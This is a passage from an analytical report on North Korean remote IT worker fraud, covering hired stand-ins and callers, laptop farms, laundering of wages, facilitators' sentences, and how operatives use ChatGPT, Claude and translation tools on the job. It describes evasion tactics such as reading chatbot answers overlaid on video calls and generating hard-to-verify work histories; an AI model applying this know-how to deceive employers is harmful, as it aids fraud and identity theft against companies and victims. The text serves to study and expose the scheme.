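Microsoft wrote in June 2025 that North Korean workers were experimenting with voice-changing software, but that it had not seen them combine AI voice and video. In a March 2026 post, Microsoft reported that it had observed Jasper Sleet workers using voice-changing software during interviews to hide their accents and pass as Western candidates. The post mentions live deepfake video only in a general list of what attackers do, and does not report its use in Jasper Sleet interviews.

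OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had not seen the banned applicants use its speech-to-speech tools, which take in spoken words and reply in speech. This finding is limited to OpenAI's own products and to that period.

Accent-masking software changes how a speaker sounds, but it does not improve his grammar or help him follow a fast question. It also could not have helped the three men who met a Spanish-speaking recruiter. Altering the sound takes time, which could widen the gap between voice and lips that gave "Ivan X" away.

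### Paying somebody else to attend

A stand-in has a real face and a natural voice, and can answer small talk without a pause. Microsoft reported that when a job required a face-to-face meeting, workers were known to pay accomplices to attend. Otherwise they made excuses for keeping the camera or microphone off.

Eldritch and García documented how one team recruits stand-ins. Accounts on GitHub posted the same message to dozens of developers. The sender claimed to run an American job-hunting business and to have about four interviews a day, more than he could manage. He wanted someone to attend them using his name and CV. He promised help with the answers and said that five experienced developers could do the work afterwards. The stand-in would only have to attend the daily team meetings, for about $3,000 a month.

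García answered as one of the developers who had received the message. Blaze offered him 20 per cent of the salary to attend the interviews, or 10 per cent if he lent only his identity and laptop while Blaze did the interviews himself. Elsewhere in their account, Eldritch and García give 35 per cent as the share for a person who fronts the job, but the figures from the recorded negotiation are firmer. On a salary of $100,000, Blaze was offering $10,000 a year more for attending the interviews than for lending only an identity and laptop.

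Raney, who dealt with another team, told Fortune (2025) that the team did nearly all the work. They wanted to use his real identity to pass background checks and to keep the persona very close to his actual life. A stand-in whose persona is close to his own life has little to memorise and can answer questions about his home town truthfully.

Relying on a hired stand-in makes the scheme vulnerable. A stand-in who cannot program needs prompting during a technical interview, and he has to keep appearing at meetings for as long as the job lasts. He may lose interest, demand more money or talk to the police. Some recruits, like García, are investigators. A team may not need a stand-in on camera. Bitso's "Camilo" joined from what appeared to be an ordinary home connection in Bogotá, and Bitso thought that either a relay service or a local facilitator could explain it.

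### McKenzie's investigation of a caller

Stand-ins can also come from inside the team. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) follows one, who went by the name Jasmine Bell, from her arrival in a North Korean cell through her first three weeks there.

McKenzie joined the group through social engineering, deceiving people instead of breaking into their computers. Its members then invited McKenzie to two workspaces on Slack, an office chat service. Operatives used one to talk among themselves. They shared the other with the head of an American staffing agency and used it to manage personas, interviews and placements. By mid-September 2026 the shared workspace held about 190,000 messages going back to July 2022. McKenzie denies compromising any system, using anybody's credentials or taking part in fraud.

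Jasmine had no technical skills, work history or interview experience. She constantly asked questions, apologised in panic and often mentioned that she was not yet "an adult". She first introduced herself to a colleague as "a new female dev", then corrected herself. The cell had recruited her as a caller for her spoken English. Its callers take the interviews and client meetings while developers do the technical work.

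Within days of her arrival, the cell assigned her a persona, gave her two to three weeks to set up a quota of online accounts, and booked her an interview with a client's chief executive, which she attended. Other operatives, who already had contracts with the client, were to supply the technical skill. One of the cell's developers was billing the client for work on a log-in product while admitting to colleagues that he had no experience with it.

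A young woman with good English appeared and spoke as Jasmine, and AI wrote much of what she had to say. The operatives used several ChatGPT conversations to produce the persona's university, home address and a timed five-minute introduction for interviews. They also generated work histories from a fixed prompt that excluded American companies, which would make the histories harder for a North American employer to verify.

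Two other women worked in the cell, and a shared workbook held roughly 1,200 prepared female identities across eight countries. A separate sheet contained the personal and bank details of three real American women. The cell was thus creating personas to suit its callers, whereas a face swap fits a worker's face to an identity the team already has. A team that can choose both the caller and the persona has less need to disguise anyone. But an inexperienced caller brings other problems, and McKenzie reports that Jasmine's presence caused the cell many hardships.

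The messages and the workbook are direct evidence of how the cell operated, though McKenzie alone collected them and withheld some identifying details for privacy. That the operatives are North Korean is a well-supported inference, although they appear as Chinese, Japanese and Russian in their own member list. Nine active members are listed in Shenyang and Dalian, two Chinese cities where such North Korean teams are known to live. The cell's motto also refers to *injogogi*, a dish of pressed soybean residue from North Korea's famine years, and members used the word without translating it.

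McKenzie's claims about the staffing agency need more caution. McKenzie states "with high confidence" that the agency is a front for the cell and that its chief executive, an American citizen, knowingly places operatives under false identities. The shared workspace shows that the chief executive dealt with the operatives. The member list, which the team lead described as the one shared with him, suggests that he knew they were in China. Only McKenzie's judgement supports the claims that he knew they were North Korean and that the agency exists mainly to serve them.

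### Whether software is replacing people

In June 2025 Microsoft reasoned that convincing AI voice and video together could let North Korean workers do their own interviews instead of relying on facilitators to stand in for them. Sixteen months later the FBI reported that the use of such helpers was widening. This is evidence against the idea that software has taken over the interview, but it is weaker than it may appear. The North Korean teams also need people for fingerprints, drug tests and addresses, so they would recruit helpers even if every face swap worked.

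The prices are better evidence. Unit 42's beginner needed only 70 minutes and an old computer to make a live face swap, yet Blaze would pay another tenth of a salary for a person to take the calls. He presumably thought a person was more likely to succeed, or wanted to free his own time. Both reasons are plausible given the volume of work. The cell that Nisos infiltrated had roughly 21,700 interviews in ten months. If all its operatives worked throughout, each had about three a day, close to the four a day in the message García answered. Only about one interview in 285 led to an offer. Even a caller who only doubled that rate would earn a team far more than it paid her.

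Many of the recorded failures also had causes that a better face swap would not have fixed. The Quetzal Team's two filtered candidates could not speak Spanish, and neither could "Lucas Gabriel", who kept his camera off. Vidoc's first candidate had trouble with questions about his supposed home. A caller who speaks the language well can deal with both problems, especially with a script to learn from.

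The news site Indicator reported that Contagious Interview, a North Korean operation that infects job seekers with malware, had also begun to recruit real people as intermediaries. Indicator called the approach more effective.

The evidence that face swaps are rare is itself biased. Eldritch led Bitso's Quetzal Team before his work with García, so much of the recorded footage comes from one circle of researchers, who mostly met teams applying to cryptocurrency companies. Investigators who enter a cell by offering to help it will also tend to find cells that want human help. A team with good face swap software has less reason to advertise for a stand-in on GitHub, and employers would not report the swaps they failed to notice.

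Live face swaps are an established but probably minority tactic. Language models are likely to be much more common in interviews because they cost almost nothing and can help a worker, a caller or a hired stand-in equally well. The behaviour of one Bitso applicant, "Lucas Gabriel", also suggests a preference for simple methods. Bitso's author had seen an internal chat in which operatives warned one another that a certain company would record their faces and post them online. "Lucas Gabriel" therefore had good reason to disguise his face, but he left his camera off instead.

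## Laptop farms and paid helpers

An applicant who gets the job still needs a real bank account for the wages and someone in the right country to receive the employer's laptop at a real home address. AI helps only a little with this. OpenAI saw operators use ChatGPT to write advertisements recruiting Americans to receive laptops, and the FBI reported in July 2025 that facilitators had helped workers buy AI subscriptions.

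### What happens to the laptop

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona for one of the largest North Korean schemes that American prosecutors have charged. She was living in a trailer without running water when she started, according to the AARP podcast *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*. By January 2023 she could afford to move into a four-bedroom house with a roommate.

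A news account in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, describes her daily work. When a company hired one of her workers, she helped submit falsified tax forms and other documents. In April 2022 a man calling himself Max, whom a company had just hired as an American, messaged her about the form that establishes a new employee's right to work in the United States. When a laptop arrived, she unpacked it, installed remote access software and switched it on so the worker could log in. She also fixed faulty connections. Sticky notes on the machines showed which company and persona each belonged to.

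The employer then sees its own laptop connected to the internet from an American house. The worker sees the laptop's screen and controls it from abroad. Some facilitators use a small device attached to the laptop, rather than installed software, to send the keyboard, video and mouse signals over the internet.

Chapman sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad from Arizona, including several shipments to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Agents found more than 90 laptops when they searched her home in October 2023. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the fraud involved 309 American companies, two foreign ones and 68 stolen identities, and generated more than $17 million in revenue. The companies included an aerospace manufacturer, a carmaker and one of the five largest television networks. The workers collected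 job adverts from companies they particularly wanted to join. They also tried to get into two government agencies, mostly without success.

Kejia Wang of New Jersey ran a larger organisation across several homes. He supervised at least five other facilitators, who together kept hundreds of company computers. One was Zhenxing Wang, who hosted laptops at his home. In 2023 Kejia Wang travelled to Shenyang and Dandong in China to discuss the scheme with overseas participants, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. Between about 2021 and October 2024 the group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies and earned more than $5 million, according to the US Justice Department. One of the workers took export-controlled files from a defence contractor.

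Chapman's workers earned an average of about $55,000 from each employer and the Wangs' about $50,000, well under a year's salary for most American software developers. Many of the jobs were therefore probably short or part-time, although prosecutors in another case found employers who had paid the same worker for years.

### How the wages reach North Korea

Chapman forged payroll cheques that some employers sent in the names of the stolen identities. Other employers paid wages by direct deposit into her own accounts. She then transferred money to people overseas.

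An obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the pay of many unrelated employees goes into one woman's bank account. The FBI advises employers to look for staff who share bank details. The Wangs avoided the problem by setting up shell companies with no employees or business of their own, such as Hopana Tech and Independent Lab, so that employers appeared to be paying a contractor. Millions of dollars passed through the companies' accounts, and the Wangs sent much of it abroad. In June 2025, investigators seized 29 accounts used to launder the scheme's revenue and found only tens of thousands of dollars in them.

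From 2021, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website that sold and rented stolen identities to overseas workers, who used them on freelance job sites. He managed as many as 871 identities and paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to host computers. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*, his clients could be paid without opening an account at an American bank. They received their earnings through money transmitters, which are businesses that move funds for customers, and sent the money on to foreign accounts.

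Prosecutors gave their fullest account of the North Korean side of the scheme in December 2024, when a grand jury in St. Louis indicted 14 North Koreans. The Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* alleges that they worked for Yanbian Silverstar and Volasys Silverstar and generated at least $88 million in about six years. The two companies employed at least 130 workers, whom they called "IT Warriors", and held "socialism competitions" that awarded bonuses and other prizes to the top earners.

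Some of the workers had orders to meet the usual quota of at least $10,000 a month. If 130 people worked throughout the six years, $88 million comes to about $9,400 a month each, which is close to the quota. However, some of the money came from extorting employers, and the number of workers may have changed. The conspirators allegedly used American and Chinese banks to send the proceeds to accounts in China. By the time of the indictment, the United States had seized about $2.3 million from the group, less than 3 per cent of the alleged total. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

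The money may change form before it reaches the state. In March 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned six people and two companies for helping the scheme, mainly with its finances. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* describes several parts of the network:

- Nguyen Quang Viet, who runs a company in Vietnam, converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Some of it came from workers connected with Amnokgang, a North Korean company that manages teams abroad.
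- Do Phi Khanh probably let Kim Se Un, a North Korean already under sanctions for nuclear procurement, open bank accounts in his name to launder workers' earnings. Hoang Van Nguyen also helped Kim to open accounts and trade cryptocurrency.
- Yun Song Guk led a team of freelancers in Boten, a town in Laos. He and Hoang Minh Quang made several dozen transactions, worth more than $70,000, related to the team's work. Another associate, York Louis Celestino Herrera, helped Yun to develop freelance contracts.

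Sanctions freeze any property these people hold in the United States, and foreign banks that knowingly handle significant transactions for them risk penalties. The Treasury can impose sanctions without a trial, so its findings have been tested less than a guilty plea. The amounts are also small compared with the $88 million in the St. Louis case. No single case follows one salary all the way from payroll to ministry, so the route has to be pieced together from several. The payment records that DTEX studied cover only the last step.

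### What the helpers earned and what they lost

Between July 2025 and May 2026, American courts sentenced at least ten facilitators. All ten had pleaded guilty or accepted a plea agreement.

| Facilitator | Sentence | Wages or revenue from the scheme | Facilitator's own pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 102 months (July 2025) | More than $17 million | $176,850 |
| Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong | 15 months (December 2025) | More than $970,000 | Not stated |
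| Oleksandr Didenko | 60 months (February 2026) | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Not stated |
| Alexander Paul Travis | 12 months (March 2026) | $1.28 million, with Salazar and Phagnasay | At least $51,397 |
| Jason Salazar | Three years' probation (March 2026) | As for Travis | At least $4,500 |
| Audricus Phagnasay | Three years' probation (March 2026) | As for Travis | At least $3,450 |
| Kejia Wang | 108 months (April 2026) | More than $5 million, with Zhenxing Wang | Share of nearly $700,000 |
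| Zhenxing Wang | 92 months (April 2026) | As for Kejia Wang | Share of nearly $700,000 |
| Matthew Knoot | 18 months (May 2026) | More than $250,000 | $15,100 |
| Erick Prince | 18 months (May 2026) | More than $943,000, with others | $89,000 |

Chapman's figure, from Fortune (2025), is the sum she charged the North Koreans, about 1 per cent of the revenue. Knoot kept about 6 per cent, and the Wangs and the other facilitators in their group kept about 14 per cent. Blaze, the recruiter who negotiated with García, offered 10 per cent for an identity and a laptop connection. A host like Chapman, who served many workers for fees, took a much smaller share than somebody who organised the business.

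Courts can order facilitators to forfeit far more than they earned. Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay lent their identities to workers abroad. Phagnasay earned about $3,450 and must forfeit $681,926. The three men's forfeitures total $1,285,067, almost exactly what employers paid in salaries in the scheme, so the court seems to have made each man forfeit the wages earned in his name, including money he had passed on. These figures come from the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*. The news site CyberScoop reported that two of the men were sentenced to probation and fined $2,000 each.

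Vong's case shows that a willing American needs little disguise. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, he worked with a man in Shenyang to get himself hired as a software developer by lying about his education and experience. The Record's *Maryland man sentenced for N. Korea IT worker scheme* reports that he had 13 employers and that the work included contracts for US government agencies, among them the Federal Aviation Administration. His name, face and citizenship were genuine, but his claimed skills were false and someone else did the work.

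For employers, the clean-up can cost more than the wages. The four or more companies that paid over $250,000 to workers on Knoot's farm spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their devices and networks. In Prince's case, companies paid about $943,000 in salaries, for which they received some work, and more than $1 million for the same kind of repairs.

### More farms with fewer laptops

Keeping 90 laptops in one home is efficient for the workers, but a single search puts all of them at risk. In October 2026 the FBI reported that teams had moved to more farms with fewer laptops at each, so that a raid or a helper's arrest would do less damage to their operations.

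Successive searches have found fewer devices at each location. In October 2024 agents recovered more than 70 laptops and remote access devices from eight places connected with the Wangs, an average of about nine from each. In June 2025 they searched 21 locations in 14 states and took about 137 laptops, an average of between six and seven. That month the Justice Department announced a total of 29 suspected farms in 16 states, which appears to include the eight places searched earlier. In September 2026 agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 devices, an average of fewer than five.

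This suggests the change but does not prove it. Investigators chose which homes to search and may have found the biggest farms first. Some of the homes were only suspected farms, and the counts do not always separate laptops from other equipment. The FBI's statement is better evidence because it draws on the bureau's wider investigations.

The Justice Department (2026) announced the Texas searches on 13 October, together with charges against 14 people. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes the allegations in Ohio. Prosecutors there allege that two Americans and their partners in China placed workers at more than 70 companies from 2019 and collected about $3 million. They accuse one American of supplying his name and a fraudulent driving licence, and the other of hosting laptops under several names. They allege that a third, whom they call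 a co-conspirator but have not charged, kept about two dozen laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names. The department did not tell reporters whether the Ohio charges were connected with the Texas raids.

The security firm CrowdStrike helped with the operation, but expected closing a farm to have only a limited effect, mostly in the area of the raid. This judgement carries some weight because a company has little reason to play down its own success. Smaller farms would limit the effect further, because each search would remove fewer jobs.

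### Paying Americans for more than an address

In July 2025 the FBI reported that, besides handling laptops, American facilitators set up bank accounts and front companies, opened accounts on job sites and attended online interviews. By October 2026 the bureau had added drug tests, fingerprints and the use of a helper's own social media or professional networking account to its list. A borrowed account often has years of genuine history, which is much harder to fake than a CV.

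At least some of these services are old, though the FBI presents them as an expansion. According to the Justice Department, Travis and Salazar took drug tests for overseas workers in a scheme that ran from September 2019 to November 2022, and the three men also helped the workers pass fingerprint checks. In July 2025 the FBI was still advising employers to require drug tests or fingerprinting in person to confirm identity. These checks work against a thief who has only a stolen name, but they do much less when the name's owner is taking part, because the owner can appear in person and give matching fingerprints.

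The American helper becomes more useful when a team pays foreign freelancers to do the actual work, since one helper can provide the face and address for several people abroad.

Teams find helpers through fake adverts on well-known job boards, often for simple freelance tasks such as attending an interview or keeping a laptop at home. The recruiter usually has a cover story. He may claim to be Chinese and need a temporary presence in the United States, or to be an Eastern European displaced by the war in Ukraine. The FBI has seen workers discuss where to find Americans under financial stress online, and look for people likely to do as asked without question if paid.

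Chapman's poverty fits this pattern, and she claimed not to have known that a sanctioned country was involved, as Fortune reported before her sentencing. But Prince knew that his workers were abroad and using false and stolen identities, and Kejia Wang knew that one of his contacts was North Korean. A helper can be guilty of fraud without knowing about North Korea, because deceiving the employer is enough.

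The FBI said that workers also seek out active-duty members of the military to host laptops, and want identities that would let them apply for jobs that require a government security clearance (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). Travis was serving in the US Army when he lent his identity, but nothing in the published account of his case suggests that the workers used it to get a clearance.

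In October 2026, the FBI also described threats of violence. Workers have threatened Americans who wanted to stop helping and demanded money from companies that dismissed them. They have also hired people in the United States to go to companies or laptop hosts' homes and intimidate them. The announcements of the ten sentences in the table mention no violence, so the threats may be recent, rare, or absent from those cases.

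### The people whose names were used

The companies in the Knoot case addressed their laptops to "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the conspirators had stolen. Over about a year, the companies paid more than $250,000 for work done in his name. Most or all of it was falsely recorded as his income in US tax and Social Security records.

The same thing happened to victims in the other cases. Much of the money that Chapman's workers earned was recorded under the names of people whose identities they had stolen or borrowed. The Ohio prosecutors allege that false employment records were created in the names of more than 25 victims, including records sent to the Department of Homeland Security.

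A victim may learn of the fraud from a letter in which the tax authorities ask about income from companies he has never heard of. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office that helps people with tax problems, advises these victims to reply as soon as possible, fill in an identity theft affidavit and send in the documents. The victim has to dispute wages he never received, possibly from several employers in different years. The Justice Department's announcements give figures for the companies' repair costs but not for the time or money that these victims lost.

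People whose identities were stolen may also be turned down when they apply for jobs. Some employers keep lists of names that North Korean workers have used and reject applicants who match. The FBI warns against relying on such lists, partly because the applicant may be the real owner of a stolen name.

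## Who does the work after hiring, and with what AI help

Once an employer's laptop is running in a facilitator's home, someone has to write the persona's code, answer colleagues and report progress, often at a daily meeting. A North Korean programmer, a freelancer in another country or several people taking turns may do this work. Investigators who have watched such teams closely all report some use of AI, but they disagree about how much the workers depend on it.

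### The daily routine

*Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* (2026), by the threat intelligence company Flare and IBM's security research team X-Force, contains the fullest record of an ordinary working day. Their researchers studied spreadsheets, internal messages and browser histories, many of them from computers that North Korean workers had probably used.

In a salaried job, tasks often arrive as tickets, which are entries in the software a company uses to assign work. A worker would paste a ticket into Google Translate, ask ChatGPT how to solve it, translate the answer and search the web for anything still unclear. The worker then submitted code for colleagues to review and translated their messages, and this went on for weeks or months. Freelancers followed much the same routine with each contract, often until the job site suspended the account, and then started again under a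 new identity.

The researchers describe Google Translate as the workers' lifeline. Its web address changes with every letter typed, so a browser history shows whether somebody typed a message there or pasted it in. Much of the translation was from English to Korean. Workers typed their daily progress reports in English and read the Korean version to check they had written what they meant. One of them slowly composed a message this way to tell a new employer how happy he was to join the team.

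Jobs ended when the worker quit or the employer dismissed them. One worker struggled with Git branches, parallel copies of a program used to try out changes, and some needed a colleague to explain a solution. Managers complained about the quality of the work, and some human resources departments put the worker on an improvement plan. After a dismissal, the worker and the facilitator discussed how to post the laptop back and collect the last pay cheque. Flare's *North Korean IT Worker Employment Fraud* (2026) adds that workers may leave jobs that require regular face-to-face contact.

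These files probably make the workers look worse at their jobs than they were. Workers in trouble translate more messages from managers than workers who are doing well, and American prosecutors have found employers who paid the same worker for years. Flare and IBM X-Force withheld most details of how they got the material. One internal message they reproduce dates from July 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so parts of the routine may reflect older tools.

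### Hours, bids and quotas

Some of the spreadsheets were timesheets on which people logged their working time to the second and were ranked by their average hours. In the researchers' example, the person ranked first averaged 14 hours a day and the person ranked twenty-first averaged about 11. The researchers think those at the bottom probably had to criticise themselves in front of their colleagues, but they infer this from life in North Korea, not from the files.

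Most of the recorded time seems to have gone into finding work. The sheets track messages and bids (offers to do an advertised project for a stated price). A worker might bid on 80 to 1,000 projects in a month and win about ten, at an average of $200 to $1,000 each. That comes to $2,000 to $10,000 a month, so even the best result only just meets the usual $10,000 quota.

Salaried jobs pay better, but one may still not be enough to meet a worker's quota. Nisos (2026) found that the cell it infiltrated pursued jobs paying from about $55,000 to $230,000 a year. The lowest salary comes to about $4,600 a month before tax and any facilitator's share, so a worker with a $10,000 monthly quota would need at least three such jobs.

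Applying for salaried jobs was a full day's work. Flare and IBM X-Force found people applying for 30 to more than 120 jobs a day, and one task list mentioned assistants applying for 400. Operatives in the Nisos cell averaged about 28 a day each, close to the bottom of that range. The two studies used different material, so their rough agreement makes both figures more credible.

### How Nisos hired "Jo"

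Nisos reached the cell through a man calling himself Joseph, or "Jo", who had applied to be lead AI architect with a CV that repeated the company's advert. Rubrik, which co-produces a podcast about the investigation, says in *The Cell* (2026) that he looked like a teenager, although his CV listed years of senior experience.

Nisos interviewers asked Jo how Hurricane George, a storm that never happened, had affected his home in Florida the previous week. He said "How can I say?", looked at another screen and then described the weather. He had used the same phrase before answering other questions he could not have prepared a script for, and the interviewers concluded that he was waiting for a chatbot's answer.

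They hired him anyway, on a fake contract. Working with law enforcement, Nisos sent a laptop that its investigators could monitor to an address he supplied, which had no connection to the real Floridian whose identity he was using. The camera showed a walk-in closet with a row of open laptops, their screens displaying the logos of a healthcare company, an insurance brokerage and a mortgage company. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* reports about 40 devices on the network, 20 of which belonged to the farm.

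Jo then signed in to his own Google account on the laptop. The account held his saved passwords, including one for Discord, a group chat service where the cell kept its records. Nisos could see the cell's applications, interviews, rejections and offers there.

An administrator, an administrative manager and several team leads supervised up to 22 operatives. They went by three-letter initials and wrote to one another only in English, so that using Korean would not expose them. A leaderboard compared their output. They recorded failed attempts in a channel named "horror" so that others could learn from them. When an operative known as PJU received an offer, the group announced that he had got his dream job. Days later, it announced that he had lost it. The cell's 76 offers therefore overstate the number of jobs it held at any one time.

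The leader's total of 5,781 interviews over ten months works out at about 19 a day, including weekends, compared with about three a day for the average operative. One person could hardly attend 19 interviews a day, so the total may include automated tests, invitations or calls that colleagues took. It therefore measures the cell's activity better than the time anyone spent talking to employers.

Accounts of the cell's speed also differ. Rubrik reports that Nisos watched it submit 160,000 applications between June and September 2025, while Nisos dates almost the same total from December 2024 to September 2025. Rubrik's dates would raise each operative's average to about 60 applications a day. Nisos' dates are safer to use because the company worked from the cell's own records.

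Nisos has high confidence that North Korea sponsored the cell, based on the cell's tools, methods and structure, and moderate confidence that some members worked from Taraksan in North Korea. The AI tools Nisos describes helped mainly with getting hired. Operatives used apps to practise an accent, and they displayed ChatGPT answers as transparent text over the video call so they could read them while seeming to look at the interviewer. Nisos mostly describes how the operatives divided the work after hiring among people.

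### Several employers at once

Each operative in the cell managed between one and four personas. Google's Mandiant had earlier found one worker operating at least twelve, though a persona may be used to apply for jobs rather than to hold one. Flare and IBM X-Force found that workers often applied to web agencies, where one job can involve projects for several clients.

Meetings limit how many jobs one person can hold, because two employers may schedule them for the same hour. Members of the Nisos cell decided together who would handle each meeting. Sometimes an American helper appeared to colleagues as the employee while an operative did the work. Nisos thinks the two probably split the salary equally. The helper's half would be far more than the 20 per cent Blaze offered García to attend interviews, which is reasonable because the helper had to keep appearing for as long as the job lasted.

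Sharing a persona among several people leaves traces. In a July 2026 alert, the FBI and allied governments told job sites to look for accounts that stay logged in for unusually long periods or record unnaturally high total hours. They also warned employers that the person they deal with may change with the time of day.

Language models make some of these changes harder to notice. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that workers use AI to answer emails and keep a consistent tone across email, chat and documents. Two people whose written English differs could both pass their messages through a model and sound like one employee. A colleague might still notice if the employee didn't remember a conversation from the day before.

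According to the FBI, most North Korean workers have orders to record their screens so that managers can track their daily work, which means they almost always take data from the employer.

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has suggested that AI probably lets each operator hold several jobs that they could not otherwise combine. This is plausible, because a model can speed up both coding and correspondence. But Anthropic did not say how many jobs each operator held, with or without AI, and the Nisos cell also relied on colleagues and hired help.

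### Passing the work to freelancers

The person who wins the job may not do the work. The FBI reported in October 2026 that teams were increasingly passing assignments to South Asian and West African freelancers for a fraction of the salary. The bureau did not publish a number or a share, so its statement shows that the practice exists and is growing, but not how common it is.

The cell that Nisos described called such a freelancer a "bidder". As far as the company knew, the operative was still its employee, but the bidder did the work, which Nisos describes as a way to expand. Members sent overflow work to India, the Philippines and Nigeria. One chief executive learned of the arrangement after his employee disappeared and a developer in India demanded $10,000 in back pay for building an entire app. Nisos then told him that the employee had been a North Korean operative.

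Flare and IBM X-Force found similar arrangements for smaller jobs. After winning a contract he could not complete, one worker noted that "the dev" was working on it. The researchers also examined recorded interviews in which recruiters for a supposed start-up, C Digital LLC, screened programmers from outside the scheme. The recruiters said new staff would receive an American identity to use and would spend most of the day trying to get jobs at Western companies. Anyone who got an outside job would earn more, but C Digital would replace anyone who could not meet that employer's demands.

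Several candidates questioned this but agreed to continue. The researchers could not establish whether the recruiters or candidates knew who was behind the company, or whether it hired any of the candidates full-time. But internal task lists show that teams added people. According to one note, a new man had joined and needed to update his profile to match his own skills. Another reviewer watched two recorded interviews and chose the candidate who spoke fluent English.

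A new recruit can therefore take over an existing persona, including its phone number and work history. The persona's employer or client may have interviewed one person and received work from another, neither of whom is North Korean.

Some teams still paid programmers to do the work, even though ChatGPT was available to all of them for very little money. They would have had less reason to hire programmers if a chatbot alone could turn an untrained person into an acceptable developer. However, the FBI says that teams also use helpers to avoid detection and to hold more jobs, and the freelancers may use AI themselves. The payments suggest that teams still needed human labour, but they do not show how much programming skill the work required.

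### What Anthropic saw workers ask Claude

The most detailed breakdown of AI use during these jobs is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August of that year. Anthropic had banned what it called a large number of accounts belonging to North Korean operatives and sorted their activity into four categories:

| Category | Share of activity | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
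| Frontend development | 61% | Building the parts of a website or app that users see |
| Programming and scripting | 26% | Python code, algorithms and general programming tasks |
| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews and practice answers |
| Backend development | 3% | Code for servers and for connecting programs |

Anthropic also found that about 80 per cent of the use was consistent with active employment, while the three coding categories add up to 90 per cent. If both figures measure the same activity, at least a tenth of the total was coding for something other than a current job, perhaps a portfolio or a hiring test. Anthropic reported that operators had used Claude during coding assessments.

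The figures suggest that Claude was used mainly to do the job, at least in these accounts. OpenAI's case studies focused more on applications and recruitment. The difference may come from the people each company caught, since a team could use ChatGPT to find work and Claude to write code.

Anthropic did not say how many accounts the percentages cover, over what period, or whether they are shares of conversations, messages or something else. The table also has no category for emails, CVs or invented careers, although the report describes all of these. Anthropic may have counted them under other headings or left them out, so the table does not show how much of the workers' correspondence Claude wrote.

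The report also claims that the operators depended completely on AI. It says they did not appear able to write code, find errors or communicate professionally without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and did work that satisfied their employers. Anthropic published requests asking how to check whether the Go programming language was installed, how to use Outlook and what a standard database address meant. In others, a user asked about a smiling symbol and a colleague's cheerful message about a picnic.

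Anthropic labelled these examples "simulated", and its summary for general readers explains that its investigators wrote them for demonstration. They show what kind of question the investigators considered typical, but not how often real users asked such questions.

### Could the workers do the job without AI?

The evidence that workers depend on AI is strongest for some individuals. If the simulated prompts resemble the real ones, at least some users lacked knowledge that a working web developer normally has. Other investigators have seen the same weakness from the employer's side or inside a team. Workers in the Flare and IBM X-Force files needed help with Git, and the log-in developer in the cell that McKenzie joined lacked the skills for his task.

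But a request doesn't show what the person could do without a model. A skilled programmer handling three employers' tickets will ask a model to write routine code because that is faster. An experienced developer who has just moved to an unfamiliar language may ask elementary questions. To test dependence, an investigator would need to watch the same people attempt similar tasks without a model, or compare their code from before and after they started using one. Anthropic could see only the work that people brought to Claude.

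The way Anthropic found the accounts also affects the result. It began with recent public reports about the scheme and added information other organisations had shared privately, so operators who had already left traces were more likely to be in the sample than careful ones. A programmer who never used Claude could not be in it. If the percentages count requests, they also give more weight to the people who asked for the most help.

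Some accounts may not have belonged to North Korean programmers. Anthropic describes its users as one group, whereas OpenAI had separated core operators from likely contractors two months earlier. A beginner's question could have come from a subcontractor, or from a caller with no technical training who had to attend a meeting. It would then reveal little about the programmers that North Korea trains.

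Other evidence suggests that those programmers have considerable skill. The July 2026 alert states that the workers "often possess high-level skills" in IT. Flare and IBM X-Force report that North Korea selects such people from middle school for their ability in mathematics and science and sends them through elite institutions. Anthropic also acknowledges that the scheme placed workers in foreign companies for years before language models became widely available.

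Neither the alert nor the prompts test the workers' skill. The alert gives no measurements or examples of their code, and it says they are "often" highly skilled, which allows for many who are not. It also covers the whole workforce, including programmers with ten years' experience, so Anthropic's accounts could include many weak operators without contradicting it.

The evidence against the claim about English is clearer. Flare and IBM X-Force judged that the workers were generally at least moderately proficient in English, and found that they mostly used it to write to one another. Those who typed their own progress reports before checking them in Korean were not relying on a language model to write them. The workers still needed help, but they got much of it from a free translation service. The files may describe different people from the users Anthropic banned, or an earlier period, so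 they weaken the general claim without showing that every banned user could have managed alone.

Anthropic had little direct evidence that employers were satisfied. Its full report cites public reporting for the jobs at Fortune 500 companies, but the shorter summary presents them as Anthropic's own discovery. Neither version includes an employer's assessment of the work, and the managers in the Flare and IBM X-Force files were often unhappy with the work they received.

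Most likely, some experienced programmers use AI to get through more work, while weaker colleagues and hired helpers use it for tasks they could not finish alone. Anthropic's evidence indicates that AI use was heavy across the accounts it found and that some of their users depended on it. It does not support the broader claim that AI removed the need for training, which would require evidence about how many new workers entered the scheme and what they could do.

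### AI agents

The routine that Flare and IBM X-Force recorded involved a lot of copying between a ticket, a translator, a chatbot and the code. An AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps and checks its own results, could do much of this on its own. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes one such tool, Claude Code, which works directly on a programmer's files from instructions in ordinary language.

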